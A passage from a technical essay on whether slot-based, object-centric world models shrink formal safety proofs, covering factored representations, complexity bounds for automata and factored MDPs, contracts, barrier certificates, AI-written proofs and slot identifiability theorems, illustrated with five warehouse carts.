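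Overlap between the representations of different objects may help prediction. In CWM, pushing the red cube and pushing the blue cube changed the latent state in similar ways, while in CSWM the changes were less similar. Saanum and colleagues suggest that the shared code lets a model apply what it learns about one object to another. If so, training for better predictions could favour the leakage that a verifier needs to exclude.

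### A factored code that does not follow objects

DreamerV3, which the slot models were compared with on control tasks, shows that a latent state can have explicit parts without having a part for each object. Part of its latent state is a list of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of classes. With 32 variables of 32 classes, there are 1,024 local states and 32^32, or about 1.5 × 10^48, joint codes. Like OC-STORM's codes, these are finite but far too many to list. The training objective only requires the codes to help the model reconstruct images and predict what follows, so nothing in it ties a variable to an object.

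Such a code can be complete and still mix all the objects. We can number the joint states of the five carts from 0 to 10^10 − 1 and write each number in base 32. Seven digits are enough, so seven of DreamerV3's variables could store the exact position of every cart. But each digit would depend on several carts, and moving one cart by a single cell could change several digits.

The transitions do not decompose either. DreamerV3 predicts each of the 32 variables separately, but from a recurrent vector of real numbers that summarises all earlier codes and actions, so each variable can depend on the earlier values of all the others. Even without the recurrent vector, tables that predict each variable from the current values of all 32 would need 32 × 32^32 × 32, or about 1.5 × 10^51, entries for one action.

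### Overlapping factors in pretrained language models

Larger networks trained on ordinary text also show signs of factoring. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten language models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They then trained linear decoders to read from the models' internal activity how many sentences had passed since the last change of language and how many since the last change of topic. For each of these two counts, they found the plane in which its values differed most clearly, removed that plane from the activity, and trained the decoder again. The table gives the percentage of correct readings. Guessing would give 33.3%.

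| Counter | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other counter's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7 | 42.6 | 88.8 |
| Topic | 48.6 | 39.9 | 48.1 |

Each counter depends mainly on its own plane, but the planes overlap more than unrelated planes would. A decoder restricted to the topic plane can partly recover the language counter, and this is leakage by the standard for slots.

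Zhang and Marin-Llobet also shifted the activity from one value of a counter to another. The decoder then read the new value in 94 per cent of cases. But when they shifted the language counter in this way, they found no consistent change in the model's predictions about the next sentence. They tested only one kind of shift, at one layer, so a different intervention might have worked. The result still points to a serious risk for verification, because a proof about a decoded variable would be useless if the model's predictions did not depend on that variable.

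### Fractured and entangled networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well without having well-organised internal representations. In their view, conventional training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with one concept split into several unconnected copies, and entangled, with unrelated functions interfering with each other.

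Their main example compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display every neuron's behaviour as an image. The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing the parents of each generation. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has an equivalent architecture, to copy the picture by gradient descent, and its output is effectively identical.

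In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Viewing the activity in a different coordinate system did not remove the disorder.

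This evidence does not directly contradict that of Shai and colleagues. Finding a compact description helps a network much more when it predicts a long random process than when it copies one image. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might make a network learn symmetry. They also stress that gradient descent does not necessarily produce fractured networks.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They reply that wider training may hide a fractured representation without repairing it, since the network trained to copy the skull image also produces a flawless output despite its fractured representation.

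Shai and colleagues examine where a network stores information, while Kumar and colleagues examine how it computes. A world model could store each cart in its own subspace and still use one rule for carts near the loading door and another for carts in the main hall. A verifier would then have to check both rules, because tests in the hall would not test the rule used near the door.

### Finding the factors without knowing them in advance

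Shai and colleagues found the five subspaces by varying one known factor at a time. An engineer with a trained world model does not have such a list of factors. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, offer a method for decomposing a model whose parts nobody has identified. They describe a world model as a transducer, a device that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs with the help of a hidden memory. To test whether outputs Y and memory R form a module driven by inputs X, they compute

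f = Σ_t I( future of R and Y ; past of X, Y and R | present R, present and future X )

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one set of variables gives about another, and the variables after the bar are already known. If R is the module's whole memory, the past adds no information about the module's future beyond what R gives, so f is zero. The algorithm looks for one of the smallest sets of outputs and memory variables that pass this test, splits it off as a module, and repeats this on the rest. It also checks that the remaining memory can account for the remaining outputs.

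In a worked example, a Mars rover has seven observable quantities and four hidden ones. The algorithm first separates the camera images and the rover's position from everything else, and later separates the weather. Battery charge and internal temperature have to stay together, because temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs power. A second version of the method works without access to the hidden memory.

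This procedure is far from usable on a trained network. It requires the full probability distribution of the variables, and searching all subsets of 32 latent variables would mean checking more than four billion. When several sets are equally small, choosing a different one can change the decomposition. The method also excludes feedback between modules, so five carts that brake for each other would probably remain a single module. Boyd and colleagues illustrate it with examples like the rover rather than with trained networks.

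Two teams that study the internals of large networks have made this kind of decomposition a lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and explain how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would shift towards work that could help AI safety within 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misaligned behaviour and a concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less about how they reach their answers.

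Shai et al. and Ehrlich et al. both call for methods that find factors without knowing them in advance. Ehrlich et al. suggest sparse dictionary learning, a method for expressing a network's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns. For now, engineers usually read a cart's position out of a monolithic latent by fitting a decoder to examples with known positions. Those examples would also be enough to train a detector, and engineers would have to bound the decoder's errors just as they would the detector's.

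## Does a smaller description give a smaller proof?

A detector that located every cart without error would end the dispute over where the structure should come from, but the amount of work in the proof would still be unknown. Even with a clean factorization and exact transition tables, the five carts have 500 local states and 10^10 joint states, and the effort of a collision proof could lie anywhere between these counts.

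In the worst case, the effort is close to the joint count. But many warehouses are far from that, and how far depends largely on a few features of the carts.

### Small automata that add up to a computer

The basic hardness result concerns deciding whether there is a string that k given deterministic finite automata all accept. Such an automaton has finitely many states, reads a string of letters, and changes state with each letter. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

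For the warehouse, each automaton is a cart whose states are the 100 cells. Each letter is a command sent to all five carts, and the accepting states are the carts' cells in some forbidden arrangement. A string that all five accept is a series of commands that leads to that arrangement. This description is as factored as it could be, because each cart's next cell depends only on its own cell and the shared command.

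Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

A proof in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) shows where the difficulty comes from. It takes any program that runs in limited memory and divides that memory into blocks. One automaton tracks the program's current instruction, and each of the others stores the contents of one block. The automata read a string that records a run step by step, and each checks the entries that concern its own block. They all accept only if the string describes a genuine run that ends in "yes". Five automata with 100 states each can store ten decimal digits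 this way, so determining which joint states they can reach may amount to determining what an arbitrary program with that much memory will do.

The standard method searches the joint states of the k automata, which takes time n^O(k) for an input of size n. Wehar shows that no algorithm can solve the problem in time n^(k−ε), for any ε > 0, unless a 1985 conjecture about computations with very little memory is false. Without such an assumption, Wehar proves only a nearly quadratic lower bound for the general problem. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, although few expect one.

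Better algorithms exist for automata that may have several possible moves for the same letter. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026) gives one that takes on the order of n^(k+1) steps for k automata with n states each. For five carts, this is 10^12 steps, compared with 10^20 for a search through every transition between joint states. The saving resembles that of the sum-product method in the 2015 abstraction study, and in both, the exponent still grows with the number of carts.

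A question about a single cart can be just as hard. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) proves that Kozen's problem remains PSPACE-hard when all but one of the automata have only accepting states. Those automata then matter only because they can block a letter. In the warehouse, deciding whether cart 1 can ever reach the loading door may be as hard as the joint question if other carts can block it.

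Planning with probabilities is harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) cites work from 1996 and 1997, including Littman's, on deciding whether a compactly described planning problem has a plan that succeeds with a given probability. This problem is EXP-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. If the plan may have only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

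A verifier has an easier task than a planner because it is given the policy. Even so, Littman and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a computation's random outcomes are favourable. The hardest of these, the PP-complete problems, are at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

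*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some factored MDPs have no compact good policy, not even one that is hard to find. It constructs factored MDPs in which each variable depends on only a few others, yet no policy of polynomial size comes within a polynomial factor of the best achievable reward.

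### How value functions stop factoring

Much simpler systems lose their factored form too, and it takes only a few time steps. Take three carts in single file, with cart 1 in front and each follower reacting to its own cell and that of the cart directly ahead. Let V_k be the probability that cart 3 keeps to its permitted cells for the next k steps, as a function of where the carts start:

V_0 depends on x3 and has 100 entries

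V_1 depends on x2 and x3 and has 10^4 entries

V_2 depends on x1, x2 and x3 and has 10^6 entries

V_1 involves cart 2 because cart 3's next cell depends on it. V_2 also involves cart 1, because it averages V_1 over the next cells of carts 2 and 3, and cart 2's next cell depends on cart 1. With five carts in single file, V_4 for the rear cart has 10^10 entries, even though the property concerns one cart and no transition table involves more than two.

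Several papers first published between 1998 and 2003, and later reissued online, worked out this problem. The value function gives the expected future reward from each state. In general, it eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward directly or indirectly, according to *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013). *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a ring of computers in which one failure makes a neighboring computer much more likely to fail. The model needs one small table per computer, but an explicit value function for m computers has 2^m entries.

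The usual remedy is to approximate. Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, keep the value function as a sum of small functions and project the result back into that form after every step. The outcome depends heavily on how the projection weights errors. In a four-state example from their later paper, the agent always tries to move right and spends only about 0.1 per cent of its time in the leftmost state. Weighting errors by the time spent in each state makes the fit rank the two rarely visited states in the wrong order. The planning algorithm then alternates forever between "always left" and "always right", both bad policies. A collision proof has the same difficulty, since a good policy should rarely visit the states just before a collision.

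### How beliefs stop factoring

Beliefs about the present lose their structure in much the same way. Suppose each cart in the file is either moving or stopped. At every step, cart 1 keeps its state with probability 0.9, and each follower copies the present state of the cart ahead with probability 0.9. Each cart starts out moving with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

After one step, the states of carts 1 and 2 both depend on cart 1's previous state. The probability that both are moving is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25. After two steps, cart 3 is correlated with both, and after four steps all five carts are correlated, even though the transition law is an exact product at every step.

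*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) shows that a process's belief state soon becomes fully correlated unless the process consists of completely independent parts. Observations can speed this up. In the paper's example, full correlation takes three time steps without an observation and two with one. The factored beliefs that Shai and colleagues found in transformers avoid this correlation only when the observations fully reveal how the factors influence each other.

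Boyen and Koller's solution is to replace the belief by a product of separate beliefs after every step. The resulting errors don't pile up without limit, because random transitions gradually erase the effect of old ones. If each replacement adds an error of at most ε and each transition shrinks the existing error by a factor of 1 − γ, the expected total is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

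Here γ is the mixing rate, the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two starting states. For coupled parts, the rate drops to (γ/r)^q, where each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself. With γ = 0.2, if every cart reacts to itself and one other, the rate is 0.1² = 0.01 and the error may reach 100ε. If all five carts react to each other, the rate is 0.04^5, or about 10^−7, and the error may reach about ten million ε.

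In tests on models of a water purification plant and freeway traffic, the method sped up monitoring by orders of magnitude with little loss of accuracy. It is less suitable for a safety proof because the bound holds on average over possible observations, and the error can be large after a very unlikely series of observations. If the carts never skid, two different starting states may lead to next states that don't overlap, so γ is zero and there is no bound.

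### Conditions under which the proof shrinks

The proof shrinks most when no cart reacts to any other and the property applies to each cart separately, such as "no cart leaves the marked area". Five separate checks, one per cart, then cover all 500 local states. If random disturbances are independent across carts and each cart stays inside with probability at least 0.999, all five stay inside with probability at least 0.999^5, or about 0.995.

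Checking for collisions requires the states of two carts at a time, but not the full joint state. Every collision involves two particular carts, so the floor is free of collisions if all ten pairs are. Checking the pairs separately covers 10 × 100² = 10^5 pair states, which even a simple model checker can handle. Twenty carts have 190 pairs and 1.9 × 10^6 pair states, compared with 10^40 joint states. Probability bounds for the pairs can also be added together. If each of the ten pairs collides during a shift with probability at most 10^−6, the probability of any collision is at most 10^−5, even if the pairs are not independent.

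There is probably no general way to check one pair much faster. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation* (2024) explains why the automaton problem for two machines with N states each needs roughly N² steps. A faster method would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is much faster than trying every combination of values.

Symmetry helps less than one might expect. If the carts are interchangeable, the verifier only needs to track how many carts are in each cell, not which ones. This reduces the original 10^10 joint states to 104! / (5! × 99!) = 91,962,520, a factor of about 109. A sixth cart raises the number to 1.6 × 10^9. Slots make this reduction easy to justify, because a predictor that applies the same weights to every slot, without numbering the slots, treats them all alike by construction. But the carts must also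 be alike, which they are not if their loads or destinations differ.

Symmetry is more useful when combined with the pairwise check. If all pairs behave alike and start from the same set of permitted positions, one check covers all ten pairs. That check involves 10^4 states, or 5,050 if the order of the two carts doesn't matter.

### A chain of pushes

The pairwise count assumes that no third cart affects what two carts do to each other. Suppose instead that the carts share a looped aisle and push each other on contact. Each cart's motor can push one cart but not two. When cart 1 runs into cart 2 and the cell ahead of cart 2 is free, cart 2 rolls forward and the two stay in separate cells. If cart 3 is in that cell, cart 2 can't move, and cart 1 is driven into cart 2.

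If engineers check each pair of carts as though the other three did not exist, all ten checks pass, because with only two carts on the loop, the one in front can always roll forward. The actual floor is unsafe, but the proof fails to show this because the pair models omit a transition that occurs there.

A sound pairwise check has to allow for everything the missing carts could cause. In the model of carts 1 and 2, cart 2 may be stuck at any moment, so every push could cause a collision. Suppose a traffic rule keeps cart 3 at least five cells ahead of cart 2, and similar rules keep the other carts clear. The floor is now safe, but the check still reports a collision because a model of two carts cannot represent the position of a third.

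Checking the ten possible groups of three carts removes the false alarm and covers 10 × 100³ = 10^7 states. If a motor can push two carts but not three, a jam takes four carts, and the five groups of four have 5 × 10^8 states. If a motor can push three carts but not four, a jam takes all five, and the proof has to check all 10^10 joint states. The number of slots is the same in all these warehouses, but the size of this kind of proof depends on how many carts have to act together to cause a collision.

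### Contracts between carts

The verifier could also avoid the false alarm by using the traffic rule as a known fact when it checks carts 1 and 2. Contracts justify this. Each factor's contract states an assumption about its neighbours and a guarantee about its own behaviour. The verifier checks that every factor meets its guarantee as long as its assumption holds, and that the guarantees together imply all the assumptions.

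Cart 2 may rely on cart 3 while cart 3 relies on cart 2. The reasoning is still sound if all guarantees hold at the start and each guarantee for the next step relies only on assumptions about steps up to the present one, because it is then an ordinary proof by induction over time rather than a circular argument. Kim and Arcak's requirement of a time delay in every loop of modules serves a similar purpose.

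Suppose five carts travel in single file along a straight aisle. The verifier can prove that each cart never rolls backwards and never enters the cell of the cart ahead, assuming the cart ahead doesn't roll backwards either. It has to check only the four neighbouring pairs, which have 4 × 10^4 states in total. Carts that aren't neighbours can't meet because the order of the carts never changes. Each further cart adds one pair and 10^4 states, so the proof grows linearly with the number of carts. Swikir and Zamani's example of a building with 1,000 rooms relies on the same kind of reasoning.

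The contract is hard to find. Its assumptions must be strong enough to rule out the false alarms but weak enough for the neighbours to guarantee. If every safe system of automata had a contract that was short and quick to check, that contract would be a short proof of safety, and by Kozen's theorem NP would equal PSPACE. Almost no complexity theorist believes that, so some safe systems presumably have no such contract, in any form.

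### Certificates that avoid listing states

A certificate is a function on the states whose properties imply that the system is safe. For a rule such as "no collision", it can be a function B that meets three conditions:

1. B is at most zero in every starting state.
2. B is positive in every state with a collision.
3. No step of the model leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive.

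A run that starts where B is at most zero can then never reach a collision. For a cart that approaches a stationary cart at speed v and distance d, and can brake with deceleration b, engineers could try B = v²/(2b) + 0.1 − d. This is the braking distance plus a 10-centimetre margin, minus the gap. It satisfies the third condition if the controller always brakes in time. Ten such functions, one for each pair of carts, could replace the search through 10^10 joint states, as long as no third cart interferes.

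*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to find certificates automatically. A learner trains a neural network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole state space for violations, and any it finds become new training examples. The loop ends when the solver proves that there are none. Abate expects certificates to ease state explosion because they don't need a finite abstraction, but notes that the difficulty shifts to finding the certificate and still sees an acute need for methods that scale. One recent variant drops the solver and checks the certificate only on samples, so it gives only a statistical guarantee.

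The solver's search can itself be exponential, since the conditions have to hold in every joint state. Guestrin and colleagues developed a technique that shows when it need not be. Suppose the verifier has to show that a sum of pair functions never exceeds zero:

h(x1, x2) + h(x2, x3) + h(x3, x4) + h(x4, x5) ≤ 0

Trying every combination of positions means computing 10^10 sums. The verifier can instead remove one cart at a time. To remove cart 1, it finds, for each cell of cart 2, the cell of cart 1 that makes the first term largest and stores that maximum, which takes 100 × 100 comparisons. It then removes cart 2 and the remaining carts in the same way. This takes about 4 × 10^4 comparisons in total and gives the exact answer.

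A condition on the next step also involves the cart ahead of each pair, so each term covers three carts and the total rises to about 3 × 10^6 comparisons. The total still grows by a fixed amount for each cart added to the line. But if all ten pairs appear in the sum, removing the first cart creates a table over the other four, which takes 10^10 comparisons, so there is no saving.

Guestrin and colleagues use this technique to fit approximate value functions and to bound their error in every state, including rare ones. They report results on problems with more than 10^40 states, as many as twenty carts have. When their policy-improvement algorithm converges, its policy falls short of the best possible value by at most 2gβ/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor on future rewards and β is the largest error in a single step. With g = 0.99 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.2. If the value is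 a probability of staying safe, β must be much smaller for the bound to be useful.

### Proofs written by AI systems

People used to find invariants, contracts and certificates by hand, which made formal proofs expensive. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof. An invalid attempt wastes some time, but the checker rejects it.

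Recent results support this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET's news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, and that the proofs cover all inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

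An input of that size has more than 10^100,000,000 possible values. The proof has about 33 lines per instruction, so its length does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For programs of this kind, a small description can evidently have a manageable proof, and an AI system can find that proof.

Very long proofs have also become practical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. At one line per state, 180 million lines would be enough to list the 9.2 × 10^7 joint states of five interchangeable carts, but not those of six, so longer proofs alone don't overcome exponential growth.

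The worst-case theorems therefore give no reason to expect failure in an ordinary warehouse. AI systems can search for contracts and certificates on a scale that people can't, though they can find a short proof only if one exists. *Intersecting Dense Automata* shows that, in the worst case, checking a certificate of safety can take less time than deciding safety with the paper's own algorithm.

It is also unclear how well the results for software carry over to learned dynamics. A programmer who checks an input's length usually has a reason to think the check makes the program safe, and a prover can turn that reason into an invariant. Nobody deliberately builds such reasons into a trained network. If its rules are fractured in the way Kumar and colleagues describe, the prover needs a separate argument for each fragment.

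In software, Claude could also repair unsafe code, and OpenNET mentions fixes for hundreds of bugs. Warehouse engineers can similarly add a controller that keeps carts five cells apart. This rules out chains of pushes, so contracts between neighbours are enough for the proof. It may well be easier to change the system so that it has a short proof than to find a proof for whatever the network learned.

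### Growth rates and a decisive experiment

The table gives the number of states to check for each method, with 100 cells per cart.

| What the verifier checks | Growth with the number of carts | Five carts | Twenty carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cart alone, no coupling | additive | 500 | 2,000 |
| Neighbouring pairs in single file, with contracts | additive | 4 × 10^4 | 1.9 × 10^5 |
| All pairs | polynomial (square) | 10^5 | 1.9 × 10^6 |
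| All groups of three | polynomial (cube) | 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| All arrangements of interchangeable carts | polynomial on paper (99th power), close to exponential in practice | 9.2 × 10^7 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| All joint states, or an exact value function or belief | exponential | 10^10 | 10^40 |

Mosbach, Spieler, Feng and their colleagues tested slot models on prediction and control, so their results can't show which row a learned model belongs to. To find out, researchers could simulate floors with two to ten carts and give one network the true cell of each cart as its slots, which excludes leakage. A second network would receive the same information mixed into a single vector, and both would train until they predicted equally well. The carts would never touch on one floor, move in single file on another, and push each other on a third.

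The same verifiers would then try to prove that every model is free of collisions, using joint search, pairwise checks, contracts and certificates. An AI system would propose the contracts and certificates. Some models would contain a planted collision, to expose any method that approves unsafe models. The researchers would record how computing time and proof length grow with the number of carts.

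Ten carts should be enough to distinguish the growth rates. From two carts to ten, the number of pair states rises by a factor of 45 and the number of joint states by a factor of 10^16. If the effort to verify the slot model grows by a factor near 45 on the floor with pushing, the smaller description gives a smaller proof. If the effort grows as fast as the number of joint states on that floor but not on the others, slots help only where the carts don't interact or interact in a fixed order.

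## When does theory guarantee that slots match objects?

The counts of states and proofs have so far assumed that every slot holds exactly one cart. Unlabelled images do not show which numbers belong to which cart, so a network may learn another arrangement that reproduces the images equally well. Since 2023, several theorems have given conditions that rule out such arrangements and guarantee slot identifiability, which means that each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true object's variables.

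### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose two carts move along a line at positions x1 and x2, and a function f renders these positions as an image. A network could store the slots z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Its decoder would recover the positions as (z1 + z2)/2 and (z1 − z2)/2, then apply f. The reconstruction would be perfect, but moving either cart alone would change both slots.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general argument. For any invertible function v, the decoder f(v(z)) with latent state z = v⁻¹(x) produces the same images as f with the true state x, so no amount of image data can distinguish the two. Video alone does not help, because if the carts follow the rule next x = F(x), the mixed slots follow the rule next z = v⁻¹(F(v(z))) and predict every frame just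 as well.

Statistical independence does not identify the true positions. If positions x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, their sum and difference are independent too. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is generally not enough to recover the positions when rendering is nonlinear.

To guarantee that slots match objects, a theorem has to restrict either how the states are distributed or how they produce images. Lachapelle and colleagues list several results of the first kind, including some that assume sparse dependencies over time, similar to the sparse coupling that would help a verifier. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) also places probabilistic slot attention, a 2024 method by Kori and colleagues, in this group. The paper points out that such assumptions do not ensure correct slots for combinations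 of objects absent from training. A theorem that covers those combinations has to restrict how the states produce images.

### One object per pixel

The first identifiability theorem for objects restricts only the rendering. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, define the pixels that belong to object k as those that change when its state changes slightly:

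I_k(x) = { pixels n for which ∂f_n/∂x_k ≠ 0 }

The function f is compositional if each pixel depends on at most one object. This condition prevents two slots from rendering the same object.

A second condition, irreducibility, prevents one slot from holding two objects. Let J(S) be the table of derivatives for a set of pixels S, with one row per pixel and one column per state variable. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. An object is irreducible if, however its pixels are split into two sets S1 and S2,

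rank J(S1 ∪ S2) < rank J(S1) + rank J(S2)

The two parts then share some information, such as their position. By this criterion, a cart and a crate that only ever moves with it form a single object. If the crate moves freely, the ranks add up exactly and the crate needs its own slot.

The theorem assumes that f is compositional, irreducible and smoothly invertible, and that every joint state can occur. All objects have the same number of variables, and the slots have exactly as many numbers as the objects have variables. If the encoder is also smoothly invertible and the decoder is compositional, then each object k has its own slot j with

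z_j = h_k(x_k) for every joint state x

where h_k is smooth and invertible. The objects may depend on each other statistically in any way.

The proof works by counting ranks. Take an image of two carts, each with a left-right and an up-down coordinate, and let each cart cover three pixels. The first pixel reacts only to left-right movement, the second only to up-down movement, and the third to both. Their rows in the derivative table are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which have rank 2. Splitting off any one pixel gives ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the cart is irreducible. The argument then runs as follows:

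1. An invertible change of variables leaves the rank of every set of pixels unchanged. Cart 1's pixels therefore also have rank 2 under the learned decoder.
2. Suppose slot A draws all of cart 1 and one pixel of cart 2. Those four pixels have rank 2 + 1 = 3, but slot A contains only two numbers, so this is impossible.
3. Suppose instead that slot A draws the first pixel of cart 1 and slot B draws the other two. Different slots share no variables, so the ranks add up to 3, which contradicts step 1.
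4. Each slot therefore draws exactly one cart. When cart 2 moves and cart 1 stands still, cart 1's pixels do not change. Because these pixels have rank 2, they fix both numbers in cart 1's slot, so the slot does not change either.
5. The assignment of carts to slots is the same in every scene, since it could only switch by a jump, and everything else in the model varies smoothly.

Step 2 depends on slots with no spare room, a condition that few practical models meet.

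### Testing the theorem

To turn the theorem into a training objective, Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder g is from being compositional. Their compositional contrast adds up, over all pixels n and all pairs of slots, the product of the two slots' influences on the pixel:

C = Σ_n Σ_{k<j} ‖∂g_n/∂z_k‖ · ‖∂g_n/∂z_j‖

It is zero exactly when no pixel depends on two slots. If the reconstruction error and the contrast are both zero, the theorem applies.

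They first tested this on artificial data instead of images. A small random network turned each slot of three numbers into 20 observed numbers, and they placed these outputs side by side, so the data was compositional by construction. They trained 180 models with two, three or five slots and six weights on the contrast. To score a model, they measured how well each true slot could be predicted from its best-matching learned slot, then subtracted how well the learned slots predicted a second object. All models with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, while models that reconstructed well but had high contrast scored lower.

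In the second test, Brady and colleagues trained three existing designs on 90,000 images of two to four coloured shapes: Slot Attention, an earlier slot model called MONet, and an autoencoder that decodes each slot separately and combines the results. Each shape had five properties, so a scene had at most 20 true variables, but the models had four slots of 16 numbers, or 64 in total. Scores again tended to rise as the reconstruction error and the contrast fell, although the models were not trained to reduce the contrast.

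However, slots in all three designs also carried information about a second object, even in models that captured the first object well. The decoder presumably ignored this information, so it did not affect the images. This leakage is easy to construct. If slot 1 holds the numbers (x1, x2), slot 2 holds x2, and the decoder ignores the second number in slot 1, then reconstruction is perfect and the contrast is zero, yet slot 1 changes whenever cart 2 moves.

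### Objects that share pixels

Lachapelle and colleagues allow several objects to affect a pixel, as long as their contributions add up. Their decoder has the form

g(z) = g_1(z1) + g_2(z2) + … + g_K(zK)

Every smooth compositional decoder can be written this way, but not every additive decoder is compositional. The theorem also requires the true rendering to be sufficiently nonlinear. The sum-and-difference slots from the start of this section show why. Written in those slots, an additive rendering becomes f_1((z1 + z2)/2) + f_2((z1 − z2)/2), and its mixed second derivative is

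∂²g/∂z1∂z2 = (f_1″ − f_2″)/4

In an additive decoder, the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to two different slots must be zero. If objects are rendered linearly, their own second derivatives are zero, so slots that mix objects also meet this condition. If the rendering is nonlinear enough, and in different ways for different objects and pixels, a decoder whose slots mix objects is no longer additive, and the theorem rules it out.

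Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive decoders with ordinary ones on images of two balls moving in a plane. They scored how well each ball's position could be predicted from a single block of the latent state, with 100 as a perfect score. Additive decoders averaged 92.2 and ordinary ones 53.9, although both reconstructed the images with very small errors. When the balls' positions depended on each other, the averages were 99.9 and 78.1.

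*Interaction Asymmetry* puts both theorems into one framework. Its principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. If different objects never affect the same pixel, their interaction has order 0, and if their effects add up, it has order at most 1. The paper proves a new case, order 2, which permits renderings of the form

f(x) = Σ_k f_k(x_k) + terms such as c · x_{1,a} · x_{2,b}

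where x_{1,a} and x_{2,b} are single variables of two different objects. The variables within each object must then interact in a more complex way than this, however one divides them. As in the other theorems, the result is one object per slot, up to an invertible function.

Enforcing such a condition exactly requires high-order derivatives of the decoder, which is practical only on toy data. Brady and colleagues therefore used an approximation in their 2024 experiments, penalising the decoder when a pixel attends to more than one slot, and penalising unnecessary latent capacity. They measured the share of each pixel's dependence that falls on its main slot. The average share rose from 57 to 95 per cent on simple shapes, and from 55 to 84 per cent on CLEVR6, whose objects cast shadows on each other and reflect each other. Slot Attention with a decoder that draws each slot separately reached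 95 per cent on CLEVR6, but partly because it failed to reproduce the reflections.

### Combinations absent from training

The five carts have 10^10 joint states, and a million training images show at most 0.01 per cent of them, so a guarantee that covers only those images is of little use to a verifier.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, assume that training shows every state of each object but not every combination. They prove that an additive decoder which is right on the training images is also right on all new combinations. The encoder, however, may still return arbitrary slots for an unfamiliar image, and the encoder is the part that reads the warehouse camera. Their remedy is to recombine slots z′ from different training images, decode the result, encode it again, and penalise any difference:

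loss = average of ‖ encoder(decoder(z′)) − z′ ‖²

If this loss is zero and the other conditions hold, the guarantee extends to every combination. *Interaction Asymmetry* reports that the loss was ineffective on images with more than two objects, and the warehouse has five.

Identical carts cause a different difficulty, which Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues analyse in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (2023). Swapping two such carts leaves the image unchanged, so the image cannot determine an ordered list of positions and f is not invertible. The paper also shows that the encoder's output must jump somewhere. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, which turns slowly by 90 degrees. The final image equals the first, so the encoder gives the same slots, but each ball has moved to the next corner. At some point during the turn,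 at least one slot must have switched to another ball. A verifier would treat such a switch as a cart jumping across the floor.

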